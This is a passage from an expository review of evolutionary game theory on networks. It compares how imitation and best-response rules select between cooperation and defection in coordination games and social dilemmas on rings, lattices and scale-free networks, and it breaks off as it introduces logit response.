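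*Imitation and Efficient Contagion* (2014) analysed other networks and also found that cycles are important for the spread of efficient play. Efficient play tended not to spread through networks made of dense clusters with few links between them. The main example suggests why. A B-player at the end of a link between two clusters may copy a successful A-player on the other side, but it then has only one A-neighbour and earns 1, which is too little for anyone in its own cluster to copy it.

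## Imitation when players see further than they play

On the rings and random networks described so far, imitators could copy only the players they played against. But people often know about far more people than they deal with. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*, give the example of a firm whose employees work with a few colleagues but hear about other teams in the coffee room or through an employee-of-the-month award. Models of this situation give each player an interaction neighbourhood, which contains the players it plays with, and an information neighbourhood, which contains the players whose incomes it can observe and whose strategies it can copy.

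A larger information neighbourhood makes no difference to a myopic best-responder, which ignores other players' incomes. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer add that separating the information neighbourhood from the interaction neighbourhood is hard to justify under best response, because the rule already assumes that players understand the game. An imitator may have only other players' incomes to guide it, so seeing one more high earner can change its decision.

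### One partner, but everyone in view

The difference between whom players play and whom they observe is largest in the model in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996). In each round, players form random pairs and play once, but everyone learns how the whole population did. The discussion below uses the payoffs from the main ring example: two A-players get 1 each, two B-players get 0.7 each, and in a mixed pair the A-player gets 0 and the B-player gets 0.5.

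When players copy the highest earner, two A-players who meet by chance can convert an all-B population, whereas leaving all-A takes mistakes by at least half the players. By Weidenholzer's argument, all-A is therefore stochastically stable with six or more players. In an all-B population of 100 players with a mistake rate of 1 per cent, each of the 50 pairs has a 1 in 10,000 chance that both players switch to A by mistake, so such a pair should appear about every 200 rounds.

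In Robson and Vega-Redondo's own model, players compare the average incomes of the two strategies instead of looking for the highest earner. Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* shows that imitation still selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but only if the population is large enough. Suppose B earns 0.95 against A instead of 0.5, and one of 20 players at all-A switches to B by mistake. The B-player earns 0.95, its partner earns 0 and the other 18 A-players earn 1. A-players therefore average about 0.947, which is less than 0.95, so everyone copies B. Leaving all-A takes one mistake and leaving all-B takes two, so all-B is stochastically stable in this game whenever the population has fewer than 21 players. Players who copied the highest earner would ignore the lone B-player, because 18 others earned more.

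The timing of revisions matters too. If everyone revises at once, two A-players who happen to meet can convert the whole population in a single round. If only one player revises at a time, only one switches to A before everyone changes partners, and the A-players will then probably meet B-players. Miękisz proves that when players revise one at a time and make mistakes at a small fixed rate, a large enough population mostly plays B. In a large population, the effects of chance meetings average out, much as they do when everyone plays everyone. Robson and Vega-Redondo instead fix the population size and let mistakes become ever rarer, so unlikely meetings still decide the outcome.

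### Seeing one place further on a ring

On a fixed network, A can spread without lucky pairings. In *Contagion and efficiency*, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008) kept play local but let players see some way beyond their partners. On a ring, k is again the number of neighbours on each side, and m is the number of places a player can see in each direction.

With k = 1 and m = 1, imitators in the main example select all-B. The table shows what changes when they can see one place further. Three adjacent players have switched to A by mistake, and everyone else plays B.

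| Player | Income | Decision if m = 1 | Decision if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle A-player | 2 | keeps A | keeps A |
| A-player at either end | 1 | keeps A | keeps A |
| First B-player outside | 1.2 | keeps B | switches to A |
| Second B-player outside | 1.4 | keeps B | keeps B |

The first B-player outside the group does not play against the middle A-player, but with m = 2 it can see that player's income of 2. It switches, and the group grows to five.

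The same argument works for any k, starting from a run of 2k + 1 adjacent A-players:

1. All the partners of the central player play A, so it earns 2k. No B-player can earn as much, because B always pays less than 1 per game.
2. The other members of the run are at most k places from the centre. They see the central player's income and keep A.
3. The first B-player on each side is k + 1 places from the centre. If m is greater than k, it sees the same income and switches.
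4. The run now has at least 2k + 3 members, and the players next to the centre also earn 2k. The next B-players outside can see one of them, so A continues around the ring.

B's payoffs have no further effect, so A spreads however safe B is. When players saw only their partners, A could spread only if k was large enough for the game. In the running example (S = −3, T = −1) with k = 1, the A-players at the ends of the run earn −2 each, but they keep copying the middle player.

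Seeing more than one place beyond one's partners affects only how fast A spreads. If everyone revises in every round, the run of A-players grows by m − k places on each side. On a ring of 101 players with k = 1, a run of three A-players takes over in 49 rounds if m = 2 and in 7 rounds if m = 8.

Leaving all-B therefore takes at most 2k + 1 mistakes. Leaving all-A for good requires breaking up every run of 2k + 1 A-players, which takes at least N/(2k + 1) mistakes, rounded up. All-A is stochastically stable if N is greater than (2k + 1)², which is 9 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2 and 441 for k = 10. With 101 players and k = 1, three mistakes are enough to leave all-B, but leaving all-A for good takes at least 34.

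### From rings to other networks

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer prove that if information travels far enough and interaction is not too global, only the efficient strategy can spread from a small group to the whole population on arbitrary networks as well. They call player A a contact of player B if B can see A and everyone A plays with. Information travels far enough if a chain of contacts connects every two players. On a ring, this means m is greater than k. The condition also holds on any connected network where players can see their neighbours' neighbours.

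The limit on global interaction comes from comparing the number of mistakes needed to reach all-A with the number needed to leave it. A neighbourhood is a player together with its partners. If everyone in the smallest neighbourhood switches to A by mistake, the player at its centre earns the maximum payoff and A spreads. Leaving all-A requires at least one player to switch to B in each non-overlapping neighbourhood. Weidenholzer's condition is therefore that the number of non-overlapping neighbourhoods must exceed the number of players in the smallest neighbourhood. A complete graph fails this condition because it has only one neighbourhood.

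Wider information also changes the outcome on a random network of degree 4, where a player and its four neighbours could keep playing A but could not spread it. If the B-players next to this group can see their neighbours' neighbours, they see the central player earning 4, more than any B-player can earn, and switch to A. A then spreads and takes over from the all-A groups that survived without spreading in the simulations of imitate-the-best.

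The condition is easy to meet on a sparse network. With 1,000 players of degree 8, each neighbourhood has nine members and overlaps with at most 64 others, so at least 16 neighbourhoods do not overlap. On any connected network of this size and degree, players who see their neighbours' neighbours select all-A in the long run, however the links are arranged and whichever coordination game they play. Local play still matters, because a complete graph leads to all-B.

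On networks with unequal degrees, the argument still works if players compare income per game, but it can fail if they compare total income. A B-player with 100 partners who all play B earns 70 in total, while an A-player with four A-partners earns 4.

### Simulations with frequent mistakes

These results hold in the limit as mistakes become extremely rare. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also ran 1.12 million simulations in which mistakes were common, on a ring with the payoffs of the main example. Each run used random values of k and m, up to about half the ring. In half the runs, neighbours played each other in every round. In the other half, each pair played in any given round with a fixed probability, which ranged from about a quarter to nearly 1. Players copied the strategy with the highest income per game in their information neighbourhood.

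The study measured what share of the population's time in full coordination was spent on A. This share averaged 74.7 per cent when players could see beyond their partners and 39.0 per cent when they could not. It averaged 93.6 per cent in rings with more than (2k + 1)² players and 51.3 per cent in the others. In rings above that threshold where players could also see beyond their partners, it averaged 99.2 per cent.

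Wider information accounts for much of the figure for large rings. With at most 60 players, only rings with k of 1, 2 or 3 can count as relatively large. Judging by the ranges sampled, m was higher than k in about 92 per cent of the runs on these rings. The published averages then imply roughly the following shares for A.

| | Players see beyond their partners | Players do not |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively large ring | 99% | 33% |
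| Other rings | 68% | 39% |

A larger population seems to have helped A only when players also had wider information, although k and m were generally larger in the "other rings" row, which confounds the comparison. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also controlled statistically for where each starting arrangement would have led without mistakes. The effects of k, m and the frequency of play remained, but a larger population no longer helped A unless players could see beyond their partners.

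More interaction consistently reduced A's share. In the main statistical model, each extra neighbour per side lowered the odds of A (the ratio of A's share to B's) by about 17 per cent, while each extra place of vision raised them by about 8 per cent. If k and m each rise by one, the odds fall by about 10 per cent. Larger neighbourhoods let players see further but also give them more partners, which helps explain why they favoured B in these runs even though a larger k can help A in theory. Once m was above k, seeing even further brought A no additional benefit.

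Playing less often helped A whether or not players had wider information.

| | Players see beyond their partners | Players do not |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours play in every round | 63.9% | 26.4% |
| Neighbours sometimes skip a game | 85.5% | 51.7% |

Luck is the likely reason, as in the model with random pairs. Suppose k = 1 and two adjacent players switch to A in an all-B population. If neighbours always play, each of the two averages 0.5 per game and the B-player next to it averages 0.6, so A does not spread. If the game between an A-player and its B-neighbour does not take place, the A-player may play only its A-neighbour and average 1. The B-player then sees A earning the maximum and copies it.

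Changing how players broke ties or when they revised made almost no difference, with A's share at 55.8 or 55.9 per cent in each case. But the timing varied very little, since either everyone revised in every round or each player skipped a revision with a probability of at most 10 per cent. No run had players revise one at a time, the condition under which Miękisz's large populations mostly played B.

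### When one partner can ruin the result

In the main example, an A-player with one B-partner out of four still earns three quarters of the maximum. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer also studied minimum-effort games, where a single partner can do much more damage. Their example is a team of programmers who each write part of a program, and a bug in any part makes the whole program fail. Each player chooses an effort level and earns the lowest effort among itself and its partners, minus an amount proportional to its own effort.

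Suppose effort can be 1 or 2 and costs half its level. Players earn 1 each if everyone chooses 2, and 0.5 each if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 2 earns nothing if any partner chooses 1. Both uniform states are equilibria.

If players see only their partners, low effort is the only long-run outcome on every network. A player who drops to low effort by mistake still earns 0.5, while each of its high-effort partners now earns 0. The player sees no one earning more, so it never switches back. The whole population can therefore move to low effort one mistake at a time. Returning to high effort takes at least two simultaneous mistakes, because a lone high-effort player earns 0. The proof covers both imitate-the-best and proportional imitation, and different players may use different rules.

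When players see further than they play, the long-run outcome depends on the network. It is high effort if there are more non-overlapping neighbourhoods than players in the smallest neighbourhood, and low effort if there are fewer. If the two numbers are equal, both outcomes are stochastically stable.

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer apply this test to a firm of 13 people that starts with two departments of six and a board made up of the firm's head and two members of each department. The smallest neighbourhood, the head's, has five people, and at most two neighbourhoods can be picked without overlap, so the firm ends up at low effort. Splitting the departments into four teams of three, each with its leader on the board, reduces the smallest neighbourhood to three people and allows four neighbourhoods to be picked without overlap. The firm then ends up at high effort, provided that information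 passes between teams.

Best-responders would end up at low effort in both versions of the firm, however much they could see. Their best reply is always to match the lowest effort among their partners, so one player who drops to low effort by mistake can lead everyone else to do the same. In the firm with small teams, information from outside the team therefore keeps imitators from ending up at low effort, but it doesn't help best-responders.

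The reorganised firm is slow to reach high effort, however, because it needs three simultaneous mistakes. With a mistake rate of 1 per cent, this takes of the order of a million rounds, whereas an imitating population with only local information takes of the order of 100 rounds to reach low effort.

The proof for wider information also covers fewer imitation rules. It applies to imitate-the-best and to a version of proportional imitation in which players judge each strategy by its highest visible income. It does not cover ordinary proportional imitation, in which a high-effort player at the edge of a group may copy a low-effort neighbour who earns more.

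### Playing with anyone but seeing only a few

Khan (2013), in *Coordination under Global Random Interaction and Local Imitation*, reversed the arrangement. Players meet random partners from the whole population but see only their neighbours on a network. Each player has one partner per round and copies the highest earner they can see. One of Khan's examples is punctuality, since people have appointments with many different people but compare experiences only with their acquaintances. Everyone does best if everyone is on time, but a punctual person who has to wait would have done better to arrive late.

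All-A is stochastically stable on every connected network of at least six players. When two A-players meet, they earn the maximum payoff and their neighbours copy them, so A can spread link by link if enough lucky meetings follow. But on some networks all-B is stochastically stable as well, because two mistakes can also be enough to leave all-A.

A line of players shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone plays A until the two players at one end switch to B by mistake and then meet the third and fourth players in the line. The B-players earn 0.5 each and their partners earn 0. The third player sees only the second and the fourth, so the highest earner it sees is a B-player, and it switches. The fourth sees the fifth, who has met another A-player and earned 1, so it keeps A. If the three B-players next meet the fourth, fifth and sixth players, the fourth switches too, because the fifth now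 also earns 0. A series of such meetings can spread B along the whole line, even though A-players further along earn twice as much as any B-player.

Khan proves that all-A is the only stochastically stable state if either everyone sees at least four others or everyone sees the same number of others. The line meets neither condition, since the players at its ends see one other player and the rest see two. Joining its ends to form a ring satisfies the second. Two adjacent B-players on a large ring can get an A-player on one side to switch to B only if both of them meet A-players on that side. The B-player on the other side then sees an A-player earning 1 and switches back to A, so the pair may move around the ring but cannot grow without another mistake.

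## Lattices and social dilemmas: imitation and best response across four games

Biologists and physicists mostly came to this subject through the prisoner's dilemma, in which a well-mixed population always ends up defecting, and asked whether local interaction could sustain cooperation. Their standard network is the lattice, a grid whose opposite edges are joined so that every player has the same degree. On a square lattice of degree 4, a player's neighbours are the cells above, below, left and right. Degree 8 adds the four diagonal cells. A again stands for cooperating and B for defecting.

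### Clusters of cooperators

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on an eight-neighbour lattice and had them all revise their strategies simultaneously using imitate-the-best. With S about 0 and T between 1 and 2, the game was on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift. Cooperation would have died out in a well-mixed population, but on the lattice many cooperators survived in clusters.

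The reason is easiest to see at a flat front, a straight border between a block of A-players and a block of B-players.

| Player | A-neighbours | Income when S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A-player behind the front | 8 | 8 |
| A-player at the front | 5 | 5 |
| B-player at the front | 3 | 3T |
| B-player behind the front | 0 | 0 |

The B-player at the front copies an A-player across the border if 5 is more than 3T, so the cluster grows when T is below 5/3. The A-player at the front keeps A because it sees a player behind it earning 8. It would earn 5T by defecting, but an imitator doesn't calculate that. In the original model players also played against themselves, which adds 1 to a cooperator's income and raises the limit on T from 5/3 to 2.

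Defection can also spread from a single player. A lone defector among cooperators earns 8T, so its eight neighbours copy it. The corner players of the resulting three-by-three block each have five cooperating neighbours and earn 5T. If T is between 7/5 and 8/5, the block stops growing, because the cooperators around it have cooperating neighbours that earn 8. If T is between 8/5 and 5/3, defection spreads from corners while cooperation spreads along flat fronts, and the pattern keeps changing. Christoph Hauert's online tutorial EvoLudo compares the patterns from symmetrical starts to a Persian carpet and a kaleidoscope.

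In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) repeated the simulation without self-play and found the same large increase in cooperation. Their curve has an isolated irregularity at exactly T = 1.4, probably because a corner defector's income, 5T, then equals 7, the income of the highest-earning cooperator it can see.

A year after Nowak and May's paper, Huberman and Glance objected that in one of its games cooperation disappeared when players revised their strategies one at a time. Roca and colleagues found this case to be an exception. Under imitate-the-best, timing mattered mainly in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3, and under proportional imitation it made almost no difference.

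### The whole plane of games

Roca and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the game and the update rule. They varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, so that harmony, snowdrift, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma each covered a quarter of the S–T plane. They ran each game 100 times with 10,000 players, usually starting from an even split between the two strategies.

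The study compared lattices of degree 4, 6 and 8 with random networks in which every player had the same degree as on the matching lattice. A lattice limits players to a few fixed partners, and at degrees 6 and 8 it also makes many of those partners neighbours of each other. A random network of equal degree limits players to a few fixed partners without making many of them neighbours, so the comparison separates the two effects.

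To summarise a map, they averaged the final share of cooperators over all the games of one type. In a well-mixed population that starts from an even split, this average, the cooperation index, is 1 for harmony, 0.5 for snowdrift, 0.5 for the stag hunt and 0 for the prisoner's dilemma. Only the stag hunt's index depends on the starting split. It is 0.25 if a third of the players begin with A and 0.75 if two thirds do.

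In *Individual strategy update and emergence of cooperation in social networks*, Roca, Sánchez and Cuesta (2012) later compared three rules along one line of games in each dilemma. The table gives the effect of the eight-neighbour lattice relative to a well-mixed population.

| Game | Imitate-the-best | Proportional imitation | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | large gain in cooperation | clear but smaller gain | little change |
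| Snowdrift | gain, except when T is close to 2 | loss, except when T is close to 1 | small gains and losses |
| Prisoner's dilemma | marked gain | gain only when T is close to 1 and S close to 0 | very slight gain in the same games |

The flat-front calculation explains most of the first column. For any S, an A-player at the front earns 5 + 3S and a B-player earns 3T, so A advances under imitate-the-best when T − S is below 5/3. For degree 6, the limit is 2. Roca and colleagues found that the lines set by these limits were the most important boundaries between cooperation and defection on their maps.

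At degree 8, A's flat fronts advance in 94 per cent of the stag hunts on the map but only 22 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. At degree 6 the shares are 100 and 50 per cent. These are shares of the map's area rather than cooperation indices, since pockets of defectors can survive where A advances. In the prisoner's dilemma, lattices helped much only under imitate-the-best. In the stag hunt, they helped under every imitation rule tested, though only weakly when players copied neighbours with a probability proportional to income.

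An earlier study by Hauert concluded that the benefits of space for cooperation hardly depended on the update rule. Roca and colleagues attribute the disagreement to run length. Hauert stopped after 48 rounds on a grid of 51 by 51 players, but populations of that size need well over 1,000 rounds to settle under rules that involve chance.

### Why common neighbours help cooperation

Under proportional imitation, random networks helped cooperation slightly in stag hunts, and the effect faded as degree rose. The lattice of degree 4 gave similar results, but at degrees 6 and 8 the lattice helped cooperation far more than random networks did.

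The difference is clustering, the share of pairs of a player's neighbours that are linked to each other. It is zero on the lattice of degree 4, 40 per cent on the lattice of degree 6 and about 43 per cent on the lattice of degree 8. Two earlier groups had disagreed about whether clustering mattered for cooperation, and Roca and colleagues point out that the group that found no effect had used lattices of degree 4, which have no clustering.

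They also rewired about 1 per cent of a lattice's links at random to create a small-world network, in which a few shortcuts greatly reduce the distance between players but leave most of the clustering intact. The population reached almost the same final outcomes as on the lattice, but faster, which implies that clustering affected the outcome and distance affected the speed.

On a clustered network, a B-player that copies a successful A-player is probably already linked to some of that player's A-neighbours. It therefore does fairly well playing A, and other B-players can then copy it. On a random network, the new A-player's other neighbours are usually not linked to the player it copied, and most of them may play B.

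One of Roca and colleagues' stag hunts, with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, shows how this works on an eight-neighbour lattice. The threshold x* is 65 per cent, so B is risk-dominant and a well-mixed population that starts from an even split ends up at all-B. At a flat front, the three rules have these effects:

| | A-player at the front | B-player at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Current income | 3.05 | 1.95 |
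| Income after switching, if nobody else switches | 3.25 | −0.25 |
| Imitate-the-best | keeps A | switches to A |
| Proportional imitation | keeps A | switches to A with probability 1/32 |
| Best response | switches to B | keeps B |

With the same players, payoffs and network, A spreads under both imitation rules, while B spreads under best response. In the simulations, proportional imitators reached all-A from an even split. Players using imitate-the-best reached it even when only a third of them started with A, and they did so much faster.

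Raducha and San Miguel's finding that proportional imitators, like best-responders, reach the risk-dominant equilibrium therefore applies to networks with few triangles but not to clustered lattices. The 2012 comparison confirms this, because proportional imitators playing stag hunts on a random network of degree 8 behaved much as they would in a well-mixed population. The other two rules gave similar results on the random network and the lattice. Proportional imitation seems to favour A only when the network has triangles, whereas copying the best neighbour can favour A without them.

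The starting share of A-players also matters more under proportional imitation than under imitate-the-best. Under imitate-the-best, a block of two by three A-players can be enough to start A spreading on an eight-neighbour lattice. If a third of 10,000 players start with A, about 27 such blocks should exist at the start. The boundary on the map stayed in the same place whether a third, a half or two thirds of the players began with A. Proportional imitation produces ragged, slow-moving fronts, so no single small block decides the outcome. Under this rule the boundary moved with the starting share, though the lattice helped A from all three starts.

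### Why the same clusters hurt cooperation in snowdrift

In a snowdrift game, a well-mixed population settles at the share of A at which both strategies earn the same. On a network, a player's payoff depends on the share of A among their neighbours. Suppose the two strategies earn the same when half of a player's neighbours play A, and clustering makes the local share ten percentage points higher than the overall share. The population then settles at about 40 per cent A instead of 50.

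In a stag hunt, a high local share of A has the opposite effect. It lifts some neighbourhoods above the threshold x* even if the population is below it, and those neighbourhoods then convert others. In snowdrift, a group of cooperators raises the incomes of the defectors around it by more than its own, so the group breaks up before it can grow. The loss in snowdrift is therefore smaller than the gain in the stag hunt.

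Weak selection removes this asymmetry. When Roca and colleagues used pairwise comparison and made players respond less strongly to income, the lattice's effects shrank, and a stag hunt and a snowdrift game with the same T − S either both gained cooperation or both lost it. The weak-selection formulas for random regular graphs have the same symmetry.

Clustering is only part of the explanation. Roca and colleagues' review describes a network of complete subgraphs joined by only a few links, which is highly clustered but behaves like a square lattice with no clustering. The triangles apparently have to overlap across the whole network so that A can spread from one to the next. This requirement fits the evidence that efficient play spreads poorly between dense clusters.

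Even a lattice without triangles can produce different results from a random network. In *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, cooperators did better on a square lattice of degree 4 than on random regular graphs of the same degree, in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Closed loops of four players, which are common on the lattice and rare on the random graphs, may have a similar but weaker effect than triangles.

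### The snowdrift dispute

In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli reported that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in the snowdrift game. This was surprising because snowdrift is more favourable to cooperators than the prisoner's dilemma, in which Nowak and May had found that spatial structure helped cooperation. Hauert and Doebeli set T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r and varied r from 0 to 1. With these payoffs, a well-mixed population settles at a share 1 − r of cooperators. On the lattice, the share was higher than this when r was low and lower when r was medium or high, and cooperation disappeared beyond a critical value of r.

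Hauert and Doebeli argued that the payoffs in snowdrift prevent clusters from forming and growing. Roca and colleagues object that Nowak and May's games border the snowdrift region. Neither the payoffs nor the equilibria change abruptly at the border, so the behaviour of clusters should not either.

Nowak and May's players copied their best neighbour, while Hauert and Doebeli's used proportional imitation. When the update rule is the same, the lattice has similar effects in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, helping cooperation when T is low and hurting it when T is high. In snowdrift, the change comes at a T of about 1.7 under imitate-the-best and about 1.15 under proportional imitation. The update rule also explains why Killingback and Doebeli found in 1996 that space helped cooperation in a game equivalent to snowdrift, since they too used imitate-the-best.

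In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* (2005), Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues repeated Hauert and Doebeli's study with best response instead. Cooperation now survived at every value of r. It was below the well-mixed level when r was low and above it when r was high, the reverse of Hauert and Doebeli's result.

The reversal follows from how best-responders count their neighbours. With eight neighbours, cooperation (A) is the better reply if fewer than 8(1 − r) of them cooperate. At r = 0.1 the threshold is 7.2, so a player does better to defect only if all eight neighbours cooperate, and to cooperate if seven or fewer do. Sysi-Aho and colleagues looked for repeating patterns in which no player would gain by switching, and found that the share of cooperators ranged from 75 to 89 per cent, below the well-mixed share of 90 per cent.

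When r is above 7/8, a cooperator has no reason to switch only if none of its neighbours cooperate, and a defector only if at least one does. The repeating patterns then contain between 11 and 25 per cent cooperators, even as the share in a well-mixed population approaches zero. Because a player can only have a whole number of cooperating neighbours, cooperation falls in steps as r rises, at every multiple of 1/8. In simulations, about 70 per cent of players cooperated at r = 0.2 and about 30 per cent at r = 0.8, compared with 80 and 20 per cent in a well-mixed population.

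Sysi-Aho and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions about space in the snowdrift game without considering how players revise their strategies. Hauert and Doebeli's comparison was sound for proportional imitation, but the loss of cooperation came from the lattice and the rule together. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, reproduced both sets of results exactly. Averaged over all the snowdrift games on the map, cooperation under best response was the same on the lattice as in a well-mixed population. The gains and losses along Sysi-Aho and colleagues' line of games were local deviations from that average.

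A similar reversal occurs in a game with three strategies. *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (2023) reports that a lattice harms cooperation when players imitate, and that switching them to best response undoes the harm. In part of the range studied, defection and the third strategy are related in the same way as the two strategies in snowdrift.

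### Best response from an even split

The best-response study then covered the same four games on many more networks: lattices, random regular and Erdős–Rényi networks, small-world networks, and two kinds of scale-free network. Each player had a 10 per cent chance of revising its strategy in each round, which avoids the endless switching that simultaneous best responses can cause.

Starting from an even split, the type of network made practically no difference. The averages for each game were nearly the same as on a complete graph, and so were the outcomes at each S and T, apart from small differences in the steps in snowdrift. Running the simulations ten times longer, changing the probability of revision or having players revise one at a time did not alter the results.

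This was expected in the prisoner's dilemma and harmony games, where one strategy is always the better reply, whatever the neighbours play. In the stag hunt, the better reply depends on the neighbours, yet best-responders on every network reached all-A when T was below S + 1 and all-B when it was above, regardless of clustering or the spread of degrees.

Roca and colleagues suggest that clusters need imitation to survive because best-responders can bring back B inside a cluster of A-players. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, but in the stag hunt the cluster fails at its edge. In the stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, an A-player at a flat front has five A-neighbours out of eight, or 62.5 per cent, just short of the 65 per cent it needs to keep playing A.

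Roca and colleagues infer that if people are closer to best-responders than to imitators, networks may matter less in economic life than they do in imitation models.

### Uneven starts and the shape of the front

The network matters under best response when the two strategies start with unequal shares. Roca and colleagues repeated the simulations with a third of the players starting with A. A well-mixed population then reaches all-A only if x* is below one third. On lattices of degree 4 and 6, the results were indistinguishable from those for an even start, and the population reached all-A whenever x* was below one half. Roughly twice as many stag hunts therefore ended in cooperation on these lattices as in a well-mixed population.

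When two thirds of the population started on A, the effect was reversed. A well-mixed population reaches all-A if x* is below two thirds, but on lattices x* still had to be below one half. Under best response, lattices therefore lead the population to the risk-dominant equilibrium from a wider range of starts, as the ring did in Ellison's model. This helps or hurts A depending on which strategy is risk-dominant, so lattices do not favour cooperation in general. The effect also appears at degree 4, so it does not depend on clustering.

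On the eight-neighbour lattice, however, the final share of A in some stag hunts, averaged over many runs, was neither 0 nor 1. Roca and colleagues traced this to the shape of the fronts, using a game with T = 0.2 and S = −0.6 as an example.

At a flat front, a B-player has three A-neighbours and five B-neighbours, and switches to A if 3 + 5S > 3T. An A-player at the front has five A-neighbours and three B-neighbours, and switches to B if 5 + 3S < 5T. When T = 0.2, the B-player switches if S is above −0.48, and the A-player switches if S is below −1.33. At S = −0.6 neither player switches, so the front does not move.

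A kink, where the front shifts sideways by one cell, changes the count:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | B | B | B |
| A | A | A | B | B | B |
| A | A | A | **B** | B | B |
| A | A | A | **A** | B | B |
| A | A | A | A | B | B |
| A | A | A | A | B | B |

The two players in bold each have four A-neighbours and four B-neighbours. For both, A is the better reply if 4 + 4S > 4T, or S > T − 1, which here is −0.8. At S = −0.6 the B-player at the kink therefore switches to A. The kink moves up one cell and the next B-player faces the same choice, until the front has advanced by one column.

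The threshold x* is about 43 per cent in this game, so a player with eight neighbours chooses A if at least four of them play A. A B-player has three A-neighbours at a flat front and four at a kink, so it switches to A only at the kink. More generally, flat fronts on this lattice stand still whenever x* is between 3/8 and 5/8, while the risk-dominant strategy advances at kinks unless x* is exactly one half.

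Diagonal fronts also stand still between 3/8 and 5/8, because the players on either side have as many A-neighbours as they would at a flat front. A cluster of A-players bounded only by flat and diagonal edges therefore stops growing until another front reaches it. When a random third of the players start on A, about 26 per cent of players have the four A-neighbours they need, so the share of A falls at first. Isolated A-players disappear, and the outcome then depends on the shapes of the remaining clusters. In some runs every cluster stopped growing and the population stayed mixed. In others, a cluster with kinks in its edges kept growing until everyone played A.

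Larger populations are less likely to get stuck because they are more likely to contain at least one cluster that can keep growing. Roca and colleagues found that mixed outcomes became negligible as the lattice grew. On a lattice of degree 4, diagonal fronts have no such range of stability. A B-player on one has two A-neighbours out of four, the same even split as at a kink on the larger neighbourhood. One side or the other can therefore always advance, which is why degree 4 produced no mixed outcomes.

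Random and scale-free networks also helped A slightly when a third of the players started with it, though less than lattices did. These networks have no regularly shaped fronts, and Roca and colleagues could only suggest that weak long-range correlations were responsible.

### The patterns that best-responders form

Neighbourhood size can also change how best-responders arrange themselves. In *Neighborhood size effects on the evolution of cooperation under myopic dynamics*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2021) varied the radius of the neighbourhood on a square lattice. Below a threshold value of T, cooperators were spread evenly. Above it, the lattice divided into two interlocking sets of cells, one mainly cooperators and the other mainly defectors, and the simplest such arrangement is a chessboard.

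Cooperators here survive by spreading out among defectors, rather than by clustering as they do under imitation. This fits the snowdrift game, in which each strategy is the better reply to the other. Shi and colleagues note that such an arrangement can give the population its highest total payoff. On a four-neighbour chessboard, every game pairs an A-player with a B-player, and together they earn S + T. Two A-players together earn 2, so the chessboard has a higher total payoff than full cooperation when S + T is above 2.

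These patterns have no counterpart in a well-mixed population, so neighbourhood structure does affect best-responders in some ways. But the patterns arise because players want to differ from their neighbours. In a coordination game players want to match their neighbours, and structure affects best-responders mainly by determining where fronts move or stop.

### Scale-free networks and hubs

Every player on a lattice has the same degree, but Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and colleagues studied imitation on networks where degree varies, especially scale-free ones. Roca and colleagues report in their review that, under proportional imitation, cooperation in snowdrift rose clearly as degrees became more unequal, from random regular to Erdős–Rényi to scale-free networks. The effects on the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma were weaker and depended more on the update rule.

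The cause is the behaviour of hubs, the players with the most links. Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators, in a snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5. It earns 37.5 whichever strategy it plays. A player with eight neighbours can earn at most 12, so the hub's neighbours tend to copy it.

If the hub defects, its neighbours copy it and switch to B. Its income then falls towards 0, and it may copy a cooperator who is doing better. If the hub cooperates, each neighbour that switches to cooperation raises its income, up to 50. Hubs therefore tend to end up as stable cooperators and keep their neighbours cooperating.

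This works only if a cooperating hub earns a high income before its neighbours follow. With S = 0.5, a cooperator surrounded by 50 defectors still earns 25, more than any player with eight neighbours can, but with S = −0.5 it would lose 25. Roca and colleagues say this is why the benefit is largely confined to snowdrift, where S is positive. The benefit also depends on players comparing total income. Per game, the hub in the example earns only 0.75, which gives it no advantage over players with fewer links.

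Roca and colleagues compared the three rules on scale-free networks with an average degree of 8. In snowdrift, both imitation rules raised cooperation far above the well-mixed level, and imitate-the-best raised it more. Cooperation rose less in the prisoner's dilemma, where proportional imitation raised it more than imitate-the-best did. Best response again stayed closest to the well-mixed result. In the snowdrift example, a best-responding hub surrounded by cooperators would earn 75 by defecting and 50 by cooperating, so it would abandon the cooperation its neighbours had copied from it.

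Hubs did little to increase cooperation in coordination games under either imitation rule. Under imitate-the-best, the review found less cooperation in stag hunts on scale-free networks than on random networks where everyone had the same degree. Hubs thus mainly help cooperation in snowdrift games, while clustered lattices mainly help the payoff-dominant strategy in the stag hunt.

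## Noisy best response: when the network changes speed and when it changes the outcome

Best-responders who started from an even split reached the risk-dominant equilibrium on every kind of network that Roca and colleagues tried. A result about best response with mistakes explains why. If players are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff, the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the long run on every connected network. The result doesn't establish how long this takes, and it depends on some details of how players revise their strategies.

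### Logit response and its potential

Under logit response, a revising player works out what A and B would each earn against its neighbours' current strategies. Call these incomes u_A and u_B. The player chooses A with probability

e^(βu_A) / (e^(βu_A) + e^(βu_B)).

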